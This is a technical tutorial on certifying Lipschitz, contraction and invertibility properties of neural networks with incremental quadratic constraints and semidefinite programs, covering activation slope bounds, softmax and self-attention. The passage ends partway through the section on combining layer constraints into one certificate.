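# Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks: Certifying That Nearby Inputs and Trajectories Stay Close

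## State what is to be certified

A small change in a trained neural network's input can sometimes cause a large change in its output. An incremental quadratic constraint limits that change. It is an inequality, quadratic in the difference between two inputs and the difference between the corresponding outputs, that holds for every pair of inputs under consideration. It is called incremental because it involves only these differences, so it doesn't limit the size of either output. Control theorists developed such constraints to analyse feedback systems, and since 2019 researchers have used them to prove bounds on neural networks.

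The goal is to bound how far apart a network's outputs can be when two inputs differ by at most a given amount. An image classifier should not change its label because a few pixels changed slightly, and a controller that reads a noisy sensor should not issue a very different command because of the noise. Testing many pairs of inputs cannot establish this bound, since the worst pair may be one that nobody tried. A certificate is a proof that the bound holds for all such pairs. Here the proof consists of a matrix inequality and numbers that satisfy it. A computer finds the numbers, and anyone can check them afterwards.

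### The network and its Lipschitz constant

A feed-forward network with $\ell$ hidden layers computes its output $f(x)$ from the input $x$ in steps:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \phi(W_k x_k + b_k) \ \text{ for } k = 0,\dots,\ell-1, \qquad f(x) = W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell .$$

The matrices $W_0,\dots,W_\ell$ contain the weights, and the vectors $b_0,\dots,b_\ell$ contain the biases. The function $\phi$ applies a scalar activation function, such as the ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, or the hyperbolic tangent, to each entry of its argument. A neuron's pre-activation is the input to its activation function. If we run the network from $x$ and from $y$ and subtract, the biases cancel, so the pre-activations in layer $k$ differ by $W_k(x_k-y_k)$. The linear parts of the network are therefore easy to handle, and only $\phi$ is difficult.

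The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert \le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for all pairs $x, y$, where the bars denote the Euclidean norm. If $L = 3$, inputs that lie 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.3 apart. The constant is global when the pairs range over all inputs and local when they range over a stated region, such as a small box around one image. Computing it exactly is hard even for networks of modest size, so the usual aim is an upper bound. Any upper bound gives a valid guarantee, and a smaller one gives a more useful guarantee.

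The simplest bound follows from a rule about composition, which Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove in two lines: the Lipschitz constant of one function applied after another is at most the product of their constants. A matrix stretches vectors by at most its largest singular value, written $\lVert W\rVert$, and the ReLU and hyperbolic tangent have constant 1. Hence

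$$L \le \lVert W_\ell\rVert\,\lVert W_{\ell-1}\rVert\cdots\lVert W_0\rVert .$$

This is the norm-product bound. It takes almost no time to compute but is often far too large, because it assumes that the direction each layer stretches most passes unchanged through the activation functions and lines up with the direction the next layer stretches most.

A network with one input and two ReLU neurons shows the problem. Take $W_0 = (1,-1)^\top$, $W_1 = (1,-1)$ and no biases, so that $f(x) = \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x) = x$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Each weight matrix has norm $\sqrt2$, so the norm-product bound is 2. The bound is twice the true constant because it allows for both neurons being active at once, which never happens.

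*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) compares its results with a common baseline, a "naive lower bound" equal to the norm of the matrix product $W_\ell\cdots W_0$. In the example above, this product is the number 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant, so its norm is not a lower bound. The norm is a lower bound when some input gives every neuron slope 1 at once, for instance when all the ReLUs are active throughout a small region.

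### Quadratic forms, matrix inequalities and the S-procedure

Squaring both sides of the Lipschitz inequality turns it into a statement about a quadratic form, an expression $v^\top M v$ with a symmetric matrix $M$. This form is non-negative for every vector $v$ exactly when $M$ has no negative eigenvalue, so we can verify the inequality for all vectors by checking one matrix. Such a matrix is called positive semidefinite, written $M \succeq 0$, and $M \preceq 0$ means that $-M$ is positive semidefinite.

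Some entries of $M$ are often unknown. If the entries of $M$ are linear functions of the unknowns, plus constants, the requirement $M \succeq 0$ or $M \preceq 0$ is a linear matrix inequality (LMI). Minimising a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs is a semidefinite program (SDP). The unknowns that satisfy an LMI form a convex set, so every local minimum of an SDP is global.

What remains is to bring in facts about the activation functions. Suppose one knows that the quadratic forms $q_1,\dots,q_m$ are non-negative on the vectors of interest and wants to show the same of another form, $q_0$. The S-procedure looks for weights $s_1,\dots,s_m \ge 0$ such that

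$$q_0(v) - \sum_{i=1}^m s_i\, q_i(v) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every vector } v .$$

If such weights exist, then $q_0 \ge \sum s_i q_i \ge 0$ wherever the known forms are non-negative, which completes the proof. The weights enter linearly, so finding them means solving an LMI.

A single neuron is enough to see this work in two variables. Let $a$ be the change in its pre-activation between two runs and $b$ the change in its output. For a ReLU or hyperbolic tangent the ratio $b/a$ always lies between 0 and 1, so $b$ has the same sign as $a$ and is no larger in size. That gives the known inequality $b(a-b) \ge 0$. The goal is to prove $\rho a^2 - b^2 \ge 0$ with $\rho$ as small as possible. Subtracting $s$ times the known form leaves

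$$\rho a^2 - b^2 - s\,b(a-b) = \begin{bmatrix} a \\ b\end{bmatrix}^\top \begin{bmatrix} \rho & -s/2 \\ -s/2 & s-1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} a \\ b\end{bmatrix}.$$

A symmetric two-by-two matrix is positive semidefinite when its diagonal entries and its determinant are non-negative. The determinant condition is $\rho(s-1) \ge s^2/4$, so for a given $s > 1$ the smallest allowed value is $\rho = s^2/(4(s-1))$. This is minimized at $s = 2$, where $\rho = 1$ and the remainder is $a^2 - 2ab + b^2 = (a-b)^2$, which is non-negative. The certified Lipschitz bound is $\sqrt\rho = 1$, which is also the neuron's true constant. Minimizing $\rho$ with $\rho$ and $s$ as unknowns is a small semidefinite program, and the programs for whole networks have the same structure.

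With one known form, a weight exists whenever the implication is true, provided some vector makes the known form strictly positive. This is the S-lemma, which the control theorist Vladimir Yakubovich proved in 1971. With several known forms, finding weights still proves the implication, but Derinkuyu and Pınar (2006) stress in *On the S-procedure and some variants* that a true implication may have no such weights.

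Pólik and Terlaky (2007), in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*, give an example with two variables. The inequalities $u^2 \ge 1$, $v^2 \ge 1$, $u \ge 0$ and $v \ge 0$ together imply $uv \ge 1$, but no choice of weights proves it. Subtracting the weighted inequalities leaves the quadratic part $uv - s_1u^2 - s_2v^2$, which is negative whenever $v = -u \neq 0$ and outweighs the linear terms when $u$ is large, since their weights are fixed. The method therefore misses some true implications, but it is faster, because solving a general system of quadratic inequalities can take exponential work and solving an LMI takes much less.

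Each neuron in a network gives at least one known inequality, so networks fall under the harder case. Any certificate found is a valid proof, but a failed search may mean either that the property is false or that these inequalities are too weak to prove it.

### The property as a matrix

The properties worth certifying differ in what they require of the input difference $\Delta x = x-y$ and the output difference $\Delta f = f(x)-f(y)$. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, put them all in one form. Choose a symmetric matrix $Q_f$ and a region of inputs, and ask for a proof that

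$$\begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix}^\top Q_f \begin{bmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta f \end{bmatrix} \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x, y \text{ in the region.}$$

For the Lipschitz bound, $Q_f = \mathrm{blkdiag}(\rho I, -I)$, the matrix with $\rho I$ and $-I$ as its diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying out gives $\rho\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 \ge 0$. Because $\rho$, the square of the Lipschitz bound, appears linearly, the program minimises $\rho$ and takes the square root at the end.

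Hashemi and colleagues also name one-sided Lipschitz continuity, contraction and invertibility as properties of this type. The matrices for these three properties follow directly from their definitions. Every entry in the table except the Lipschitz bound requires equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

| Property | Inequality for every pair | $Q_f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, with bound $\sqrt\rho$ | $\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 \le \rho\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ | $\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & 0 \\ 0 & -I \end{bmatrix}$ |
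| One-sided Lipschitz, with constant $\mu$ | $\Delta x^\top\Delta f \le \mu\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ | $\begin{bmatrix} 2\mu I & -I \\ -I & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ |
| Contraction of $x_{t+1}=f(x_t)$, with rate $\kappa<1$ | $\Delta f^\top P\Delta f \le \kappa^2\,\Delta x^\top P\Delta x$ | $\begin{bmatrix} \kappa^2 P & 0 \\ 0 & -P \end{bmatrix}$ |
| Invertibility, with constant $m>0$ | $\lVert\Delta f\rVert^2 \ge m^2\lVert\Delta x\rVert^2$ | $\begin{bmatrix} -m^2 I & 0 \\ 0 & I \end{bmatrix}$ |

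One-sided Lipschitz continuity matters when $f$ is the right-hand side of a differential equation $\dot x = f(x)$. The squared distance between two solutions then changes at the rate $2\Delta x^\top\Delta f$, so the distance grows no faster than $e^{\mu t}$, where $\mu$ is the one-sided Lipschitz constant and may be negative. For $f(x) = -10x$, $\mu = -10$ shows that solutions approach each other like $e^{-10t}$. The ordinary Lipschitz constant ignores the sign of the slope, so it is 10 and on its own would allow solutions to separate like $e^{10t}$.

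Contraction is the corresponding property for a map applied repeatedly. It means that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. The matrix $P$ is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) and defines a weighted distance $\sqrt{\Delta x^\top P\Delta x}$, which shrinks by at least the factor $\kappa$ at every step. The weighting is useful because Euclidean distance can grow at first even when trajectories converge. For example, the linear map with rows $(0.5,\ 2)$ and $(0,\ 0.5)$ can more than double a Euclidean distance in one step, although all its trajectories converge to zero. With a suitable $P$, the weighted distance shrinks from the first step. For a fixed $\kappa$, the matrix $Q_f$ is linear in $P$, so the solver can search for $P$ along with the other unknowns.

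The inequality for invertibility implies that distinct inputs have distinct outputs. If it holds on the whole space and $f$ is continuous, then $f$ also reaches every output, and its inverse has Lipschitz constant at most $1/m$. This bound is useful for reconstructing an input from a measured output, because the reconstruction error is at most $1/m$ times the measurement error.

Knowing only that chord slopes lie in $[0,1]$ is not enough to prove that a network is invertible or that $\mu$ is negative, because the slopes could all be zero, and then the output would not change. Invertibility requires activation functions whose slopes stay above zero, such as the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative arguments. Continuous-time models usually include a decay term, $\dot x = -cx + f(x)$ with $c > 0$, so $\mu < c$ is enough for contraction and $\mu$ need not be negative.

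$Q_f$ can also describe a system that contains the network. Consider a linear system with the network as its controller, $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bf(x_t)$. Two states that differ by $\Delta x$ differ by $A\Delta x + B\Delta f$ one step later, and the requirement that their weighted distance shrink by the factor $\kappa$ becomes

$$Q_f = \begin{bmatrix} \kappa^2P - A^\top PA & -A^\top PB \\ -B^\top PA & -B^\top PB \end{bmatrix}.$$

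Hashemi and colleagues use this condition with one of the two states held at an equilibrium to prove that the system returns to it. Requiring the condition for all pairs of states is stronger and makes the whole loop a contraction. The matrix printed in Hashemi and colleagues' paper has $PB$ in the off-diagonal block, but expanding the square gives $A^\top PB$.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a safe radius for a classifier

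A classifier gives each class $i$ a score $f_i(x)$ and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose it assigns class $i$ to the input $x$, and let the margin be the gap between $f_i(x)$ and the second-highest score. Now let $x'$ be any input with a different label $j$, so that $f_j(x') \ge f_i(x')$. Between $x$ and $x'$, the difference $f_i - f_j$ has fallen from at least the margin to zero or below. With $e_i$ for the vector that has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere,

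$$\text{margin} \;\le\; (e_i-e_j)^\top\big(f(x)-f(x')\big) \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt2\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ is the length of $e_i-e_j$. Rearranged, the chain reads

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

so no perturbation with a smaller Euclidean norm can change the label. Fazlyab and colleagues prove the same result geometrically, from the distance between the score vector and the nearest boundary where two scores tie. The argument holds with any upper bound in place of $L$, and halving the bound doubles the radius.

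Hashemi and colleagues tested a ReLU network trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, and 10 outputs. For one image, the margin divided by $\sqrt2$ was 11.14 and the certified global Lipschitz bound was 14.38, so the safe Euclidean radius is their ratio, about 0.775. The corresponding limit on the change in each pixel is this radius divided by $\sqrt{784} = 28$, or 0.0277, because changing all 784 pixels by the same amount gives a Euclidean norm 28 times that amount. The network was trained to be robust to changes of 0.05 per pixel, so the global bound certifies little more than half the target. A bound that holds only near this image certifies more than 0.05.

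A classifier's robustness depends on the ratio of its margin to its Lipschitz constant, so a small constant is not enough by itself. For example, multiplying the last weight matrix and bias by 10 multiplies both the margin and the constant by 10, but leaves every label and radius unchanged. The factor $\sqrt2$ can also make the bound conservative, since it allows for the case in which the scores move exactly along $e_i-e_j$ at the maximal rate. An alternative is to bound the Lipschitz constant of $f_i-f_j$ directly. That constant is never more than $\sqrt2\,L$ and may be less, but bounding it requires a separate program for every competing class.

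### Origins in control theory

The idea of proving stability from coarse facts about how a component affects signals goes back to Zames (1966), *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. He showed that a feedback loop stays bounded if the gain around it is less than one. He also obtained parallel results for continuity, which is an incremental property because it concerns the difference between two responses. Lure and Postnikov had already used the S-procedure in 1944, but without a theoretical justification, which Yakubovich provided in 1971.

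Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, gathered much of this theory into one framework, and the 1997 journal version credits Yakubovich with the original idea. An integral quadratic constraint restricts a component's input and output through an integral over the whole signals, and in its basic form it does not compare two runs. The abbreviation IQC normally refers to these constraints, which is a good reason to write "incremental quadratic constraint" in full. The method of proof is almost the same for both kinds of constraint. One describes each troublesome component by quadratic inequalities, adds them with non-negative weights, and uses an LMI solver to find the weights. The matrix for a gain bound, $\mathrm{blkdiag}(I,-I)$, is also the Lipschitz matrix with $\rho = 1$.

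The incremental version was developed in work on observers. An observer is a running copy of a system that estimates the system's hidden state from its measured output. Its error is the difference between two trajectories, so the convergence proof needs constraints on differences. In *Observers for Systems with Nonlinearities Satisfying an Incremental Quadratic Inequality*, presented at the 2005 American Control Conference, Açıkmeşe and Corless described each nonlinearity by a set of matrices and reduced observer design to LMIs that guarantee that the estimate converges exponentially. Their examples included Lipschitz and monotone functions. Later papers cite the definition in their 2011 journal article, *Observers for systems with nonlinearities satisfying incremental quadratic constraints*.

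Fazlyab and colleagues brought the definition to neural networks in 2019. They observed that the Lipschitz condition on a network is an incremental quadratic constraint, and that one can derive it from the constraints that the activation functions satisfy. The resulting semidefinite program, LipSDP, bounds the global Lipschitz constant. Hashemi and colleagues extended the program to any choice of $Q_f$ and to a limited region of inputs. For each activation layer, their theorem requires an incremental quadratic constraint that holds for all the pre-activations the layer can receive from that region.

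## Write a constraint for each activation layer

### One neuron

The constraint for a layer is a sum of constraints on its neurons, so the derivation starts with one neuron. Let $v$ and $v'$ be its pre-activations in two runs of the network, and let $\varphi$ be its activation function. Write $\Delta v = v - v'$ for the change in the pre-activation and $\Delta w = \varphi(v)-\varphi(v')$ for the change in the output. The ratio $\Delta w/\Delta v$ is the chord slope, that is, the slope of the straight line through the two points on the graph of $\varphi$. If every chord has a slope between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then $\varphi$ is slope-restricted on $[\alpha,\beta]$, and every pair of pre-activations satisfies

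$$(\Delta w - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0 .$$

The proof has two cases. If $\Delta v \neq 0$, then $\Delta w = s\,\Delta v$ for some $s$ with $\alpha \le s \le \beta$, so the left side is $(s-\alpha)(\beta-s)\,\Delta v^2$, a product of three non-negative factors. If $\Delta v = 0$, the two outputs are equal and the left side is zero.

Multiplying out and doubling, which avoids fractions, gives the matrix form that Fazlyab and colleagues use:

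$$d^\top M d \ge 0, \qquad d = (\Delta v,\ \Delta w)^\top, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} -2\alpha\beta & \alpha+\beta \\ \alpha+\beta & -2 \end{bmatrix} .$$

For a ReLU, $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, so the diagonal entries are 0 and $-2$ and the off-diagonal entries are 1. The pre-activations 3 and $-1$ give outputs 3 and 0, so $\Delta v = 4$, $\Delta w = 3$, and the quadratic form equals $2\cdot4\cdot3 - 2\cdot3^2 = 6$. With the pre-activations 3 and 1, both differences are 2 and the form equals 0, because the chord slope is 1. No ReLU can produce an output change of 5 for $\Delta v = 4$, which would make the form equal $-10$.

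For a single ReLU, the constraint allows only changes that the ReLU can produce. When $\Delta v = 4$, for example, a suitable choice of the two pre-activations gives any $\Delta w$ between 0 and 4. The constraint is looser for the hyperbolic tangent, whose outputs lie between $-1$ and 1 and so always differ by less than 2. It still allows $\Delta w = 4$ when $\Delta v = 4$, because it restricts only the ratio of the two changes, not their size.

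### A whole layer

A layer with $n$ neurons satisfies $n$ such inequalities, one for each neuron. Multiplying the $i$-th by a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and adding them up gives one inequality for the whole layer. If all neurons share the interval $[\alpha,\beta]$, it reads

$$(\Delta w - \alpha\,\Delta v)^\top\, T\, (\beta\,\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0, \qquad T = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n),$$

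where $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ are now vectors with one entry per neuron. In matrix form, each entry of $M$ becomes a block, namely that entry times $T$. The matrix $T$ is the multiplier, and the solver chooses its entries. Hashemi and colleagues also give the version in which each neuron has its own interval, with $\alpha_i\beta_i\lambda_i$ and $(\alpha_i+\beta_i)\lambda_i$ on the diagonals of the blocks.

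Each neuron needs its own weight because a single common weight would keep only the sum of the $n$ inequalities, where slack in one neuron can offset a violation in another. For example, two ReLUs cannot have $\Delta v = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta w = (0.5, 0.5)$, because the second neuron's output would change while its pre-activation stayed the same. Yet the products $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i)$ are $0.25$ and $-0.25$, so their sum is zero and the summed inequality holds. Doubling the second weight makes the sum negative and rules this case out.

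The choice of weights can change the certified bound considerably. Take the network $f(x_1,x_2) = (\max(0,10x_1),\ 10\max(0,x_2))$, whose Lipschitz constant is 10. Let $a_1, a_2$ be the changes in the inputs and $b_1, b_2$ the changes in the two neurons' outputs. With weights 2 and 200, the S-procedure leaves

$$100a_1^2 - b_1^2 - 2\,b_1(10a_1-b_1) = (10a_1-b_1)^2,$$
$$100a_2^2 - 100b_2^2 - 200\,b_2(a_2-b_2) = 100(a_2-b_2)^2 .$$

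Both remainders are non-negative, so the certified bound is 10. The second weight must be 100 times the first because the network multiplies the second neuron's output by 10 and the proof works with squares. If both neurons must share one weight, the best choice is 101 and the bound rises to 50.5.

Fazlyab and colleagues originally allowed $T$ to have off-diagonal entries, which would couple pairs of neurons. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) note in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* that this was an error and that $T$ must be diagonal.

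### Choosing the slope interval

A chord slope is the average of the derivative between the two points, so it lies between the derivative's smallest and largest values. This also holds for the ReLU, whose derivative is undefined only at zero. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) derives the Lipschitz constants of common activation functions and checks them numerically by maximising the derivative. For the functions below, these constants are the upper ends of the slope intervals, and the lower ends follow from the same derivatives.

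| Activation | Formula | Slope interval |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0,z)$ | $[0,\,1]$ |
| Leaky ReLU, $0<c<1$ | $\max(cz,z)$ | $[c,\,1]$ |
| Hyperbolic tangent | $\tanh z$ | $[0,\,1]$ |
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ | $[0,\,1/4]$ |
| Softplus | $\log(1+e^z)$ | $[0,\,1]$ |
| Swish | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | about $[-0.10,\,1.10]$ |
| GELU | $z$ times the normal distribution function at $z$ | about $[-0.13,\,1.13]$ |

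An interval that is too wide still gives a valid certificate, but a weaker one. The usual example is the sigmoid, whose derivative $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ reaches its maximum of $1/4$ at $\sigma = 1/2$. Fazlyab and colleagues list the sigmoid with the interval $[0,1]$, and Luo found the constant 1 elsewhere in the literature. For the pre-activations 1 and $-1$, the sigmoid's outputs differ by 0.46. The interval $[0,1/4]$ allows a difference of up to 0.5, while $[0,1]$ allows up to 2.

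A sigmoid has slopes in $[0,1/4]$, so it is one quarter of a function with slopes in $[0,1]$. Using $[0,1/4]$ therefore has the same effect on the program as keeping $[0,1]$ and dividing the next weight matrix by 4, which divides the certified Lipschitz bound by 4. In a network with $\ell$ sigmoid layers, using $[0,1]$ thus makes the bound exactly $4^\ell$ times larger than necessary. With three layers, the bound is 64 times larger and the safe radius of a classifier is 64 times smaller.

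An interval that is too narrow is worse, because the certificate may be false. Swish and GELU have chords with slopes above 1. They also have chords with negative slopes, because both functions dip slightly below zero for negative arguments. Fazlyab and colleagues write that all activation functions used in deep learning satisfy a slope restriction with $\alpha \ge 0$, which is wrong for these two. The single-neuron inequality still applies, because its proof doesn't depend on the sign of $\alpha$.

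A Lipschitz constant $\beta$ alone gives only the symmetric slope interval $[-\beta,\beta]$, and the lower end can matter as much as the upper. One example is $|x| = \max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. With the slope interval $[0,1]$, when $x$ increases by $a > 0$, the first ReLU's output rises by at most $a$ and the second's falls by at most $a$, so their sum changes by at most $a$. This proves the correct Lipschitz constant, 1. With the interval $[-1,1]$, both outputs could rise by $a$, so the best provable bound is 2.

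### Why biases disappear

Biases cancel in the difference between two runs, and the slope constraint holds for every pair of pre-activations, whatever the biases are. The biases therefore appear in neither the constraints nor the certificate built from them.

Two networks with equal weights and different biases therefore get the same global bound, although their true Lipschitz constants may differ. The earlier example, $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, has constant 1. Adding a bias of 1 to both neurons gives $\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,1-x)$, which equals $2x$ between $-1$ and 1 and has constant 2. A bound that ignores the biases must cover both networks, so it is at least 2 for both, whatever multipliers are used. Biases affect the bound only when the inputs are confined to a region, because they then help determine which slopes each neuron can have.

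### Convolutions, pooling and softmax

Linear components need no constraint of their own. A convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image or signal, is a linear map with a large, structured matrix. Writing this matrix out lets one treat the convolution as an ordinary layer but makes the matrix inequality very large. Pauli and colleagues instead represent the convolution as a dynamical system that moves across the image, which keeps the inequalities small. They note that the written-out matrix can give a tighter bound but requires a lot of computation.

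Flattening an image into a vector is also linear, and so is a skip connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to its output. If an activation function follows the addition, its pre-activation is still a linear function of the network's input and the earlier activations, plus a bias, so the usual constraint applies.

Pooling layers replace each small window of an image by one number. Average pooling is linear, but maximum pooling is nonlinear and doesn't act on each entry separately. The maxima of two windows differ by at most the largest difference between corresponding entries, which is at most the Euclidean norm of the difference between the windows. If the windows within a layer don't overlap, the maximum pooling layer therefore has Lipschitz constant 1, and Pauli and colleagues use this bound as its quadratic constraint. A window of two entries can be described more precisely,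 because $\max(u,v) = v + \max(0,u-v)$ expresses the maximum using a ReLU and linear operations. Activation functions that sort groups of entries, such as GroupSort and MaxMin, need constraints of a different form.

The softmax turns a vector $z$ of $n$ scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n}} .$$

Each softmax output depends on every score, so the neuron-by-neuron argument fails. Changing the scores from $(0,0)$ to $(\ln 3, 0)$ changes the outputs from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.75,0.25)$. The second output falls even though the second score stays the same, which no slope constraint on that entry alone would allow.

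The softmax does have a constraint on the whole vector, because it is the gradient of a convex function, $\log(e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_n})$. Its matrix of partial derivatives is $J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which is symmetric with no negative eigenvalue. The absolute values in row $i$ add up to $2p_i(1-p_i) \le 1/2$, and no eigenvalue can exceed the largest row sum, so all eigenvalues lie in $[0,1/2]$. The change in the output is $\Delta p = \bar J\,\Delta z$, where $\bar J$ is the average of $J$ along the line between the two score vectors. The eigenvalues of $\bar J$ lie in the same interval, so $\Delta z^\top \bar J(\tfrac12 I - \bar J)\Delta z \ge 0$, which is the same as

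$$\Delta z^\top \Delta p \ \ge\ 2\lVert \Delta p\rVert^2 .$$

This is the layer constraint with $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1/2$ and $T = \lambda I$. It has only one weight, $\lambda$, because the inequality holds when all entries are weighted equally but may fail otherwise. In the example above, $\Delta z^\top\Delta p$ is 0.275 and $2\lVert\Delta p\rVert^2$ is 0.25, so the inequality holds, but it would fail if the second entry had twice the weight of the others.

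Many papers, including the one by Fazlyab and colleagues, use $\beta = 1$ for the softmax. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the smallest valid value is $1/2$. For example, with ten scores, two equal to 0 and the rest to $-20$, a tiny change to the scores in the right direction changes the output by about 0.49999995 times as much. Using $\beta = 1/2$ instead of 1 halves the bound for every softmax in the network.

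### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use the softmax inside a component called self-attention. Its input is a sequence of $N$ vectors, or tokens, which form the rows of a matrix $X$. Each output is a weighted average of all the tokens, followed by a linear map:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}(XAX^\top)\,X\,W_V .$$

The softmax acts on each row of scores separately and satisfies its constraint. Training determines the matrices $A$ and $W_V$. The difficulty comes from multiplying tokens by tokens to compute the scores, and by softmax outputs to average them. The difference between two products, $pq - p'q' = p(q-q') + (p-p')q'$, depends on $p$ and $q'$ as well as on the differences $q-q'$ and $p-p'$. If the tokens can be arbitrarily large, a small input difference can produce an arbitrarily large output difference.

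Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) use this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* to prove that standard self-attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant. They consider a token equal to zero, whose scores are all zero, so it attends equally to every token and its output is their average. If it moves slightly away from zero, the softmax shifts weight towards some of the other tokens, and the output changes faster the further apart those other tokens are. With three one-dimensional tokens $x_1$, $t$ and $-t$ and with $A = W_V = 1$, the derivative of the first output with respect to $x_1$ at $x_1 = 0$ is $(1+2t^2)/3$, which equals 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. Adding biases to the maps that produce the scores does not make the Lipschitz constant finite.

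Over all inputs, standard attention has no finite Lipschitz bound, so it also satisfies no constraint that contains a negative multiple of the squared output change. Each constraint derived above contains such a term when its weights are positive. The term outweighs the others once the output change is large enough relative to the input change, so any constraint containing it implies a finite Lipschitz bound. Kim and colleagues propose a variant that scores each pair of tokens by the distance between them, using the same matrix for both. Its global Lipschitz bound is finite and grows with sequence length $N$ roughly like $\sqrt N\log N$.

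If the tokens stay in a bounded region and their number is fixed, standard attention has a finite Lipschitz constant. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) proves this also for cross-attention, in which one sequence attends to another. For tokens of norm at most $R$, a bound that Castin, Ablin and Peyré published in 2024 is

$$\sqrt3\,\lVert W_V\rVert\,\big(\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(4N+1)+N\big)^{1/2} .$$

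For 100 tokens and matrices of norm 1, this is about 39 when $R = 1$ and about 3,470 when $R = 10$. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that requiring bounded inputs is not a significant limitation, because the set of possible inputs is finite. Finiteness ensures that a bound exists, but the bound grows with $R^2$ and can be too large to be useful.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, obtain a bound that takes the softmax outputs into account. If $P$ is the matrix of these outputs and $P_i$ its $i$-th row, written as a column, the norm of the derivative of attention at the input $X$ is at most

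$$\lVert W_V\rVert\Big(\lVert P\rVert + 2\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert A\rVert\,\max_i\lVert \mathrm{diag}(P_i)-P_iP_i^\top\rVert\Big).$$

The last factor, the norm of the softmax's derivative, never exceeds $1/2$ and is close to zero when each token attends almost entirely to one other token. Yudin and colleagues also bound it by $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two largest attention weights in the row. On a large image transformer, this bound was on average 3.5% above the true value, compared with 85% for the row-sum bound $2p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})$.

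Their attention bound holds at a single input, so a certificate needs its largest value over the whole region, which is harder to compute. If $L_{\mathrm{att}}$ is a proven bound over a convex region, then for any two inputs in that region, the change $\Delta u$ in the attention layer's input and the change $\Delta y$ in its output satisfy $L_{\mathrm{att}}^2\lVert\Delta u\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta y\rVert^2 \ge 0$. This is an incremental quadratic constraint with a single weight. A certificate can combine it with the other layers' constraints once a separate proof shows that the tokens reaching the attention layer stay in the region. The constraint limits only the size of the output change, not its direction, so it is as coarse as replacing a ReLU's slope range $[0,1]$ with $[-1,1]$.

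## Combine the layers into one certificate

A constraint on an activation layer relates the change in that layer's pre-activations to the change in its outputs. Constraints on different layers therefore involve different vectors, and we must write them in the same variables before adding them. Hashemi and colleagues start with a vector that can be used in every layer's constraint.

### One vector for the whole network

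Stack the input and all the hidden activations of one run in a single column:

$$\mathbf{x} = \begin{bmatrix} x_0 \\ x_1 \\ \vdots \\ x_\ell \end{bmatrix}.$$

The column has $n_0+n$ entries, where $n_0$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the total number of hidden neurons. A second run, from the input $y$, gives a column $\mathbf{y}$, and $\Delta\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{y}$ holds the changes in all layers. The biases cancel in the subtraction, so the changes in the pre-activations and the output are $W_k\Delta x_k$ and $W_\ell\Delta x_\ell$. These are linear functions of $\Delta\mathbf{x}$, so they don't need separate entries.

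A selector matrix $E_k$ picks block $k$ out of the column, so $x_k = E_k\mathbf{x}$. It has an identity matrix in the columns for block $k$ and zeros everywhere else. For a network with 2 inputs and hidden layers of 3 and 4 neurons, $\mathbf{x}$ has 9 entries, and $E_1$ is the $3\times9$ matrix that returns entries 3, 4 and 5.

The two vectors in the constraint on layer $k$ are then

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_k\Delta x_k \\ \Delta x_{k+1} \end{bmatrix} = R_k\,\Delta\mathbf{x}, \qquad R_k = \begin{bmatrix} W_kE_k \\ E_{k+1} \end{bmatrix}.$$

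If $Q_k$ is the matrix of that constraint, substituting this expression turns the constraint into

$$\Delta\mathbf{x}^\top R_k^\top Q_k R_k\,\Delta\mathbf{x} \ge 0 .$$

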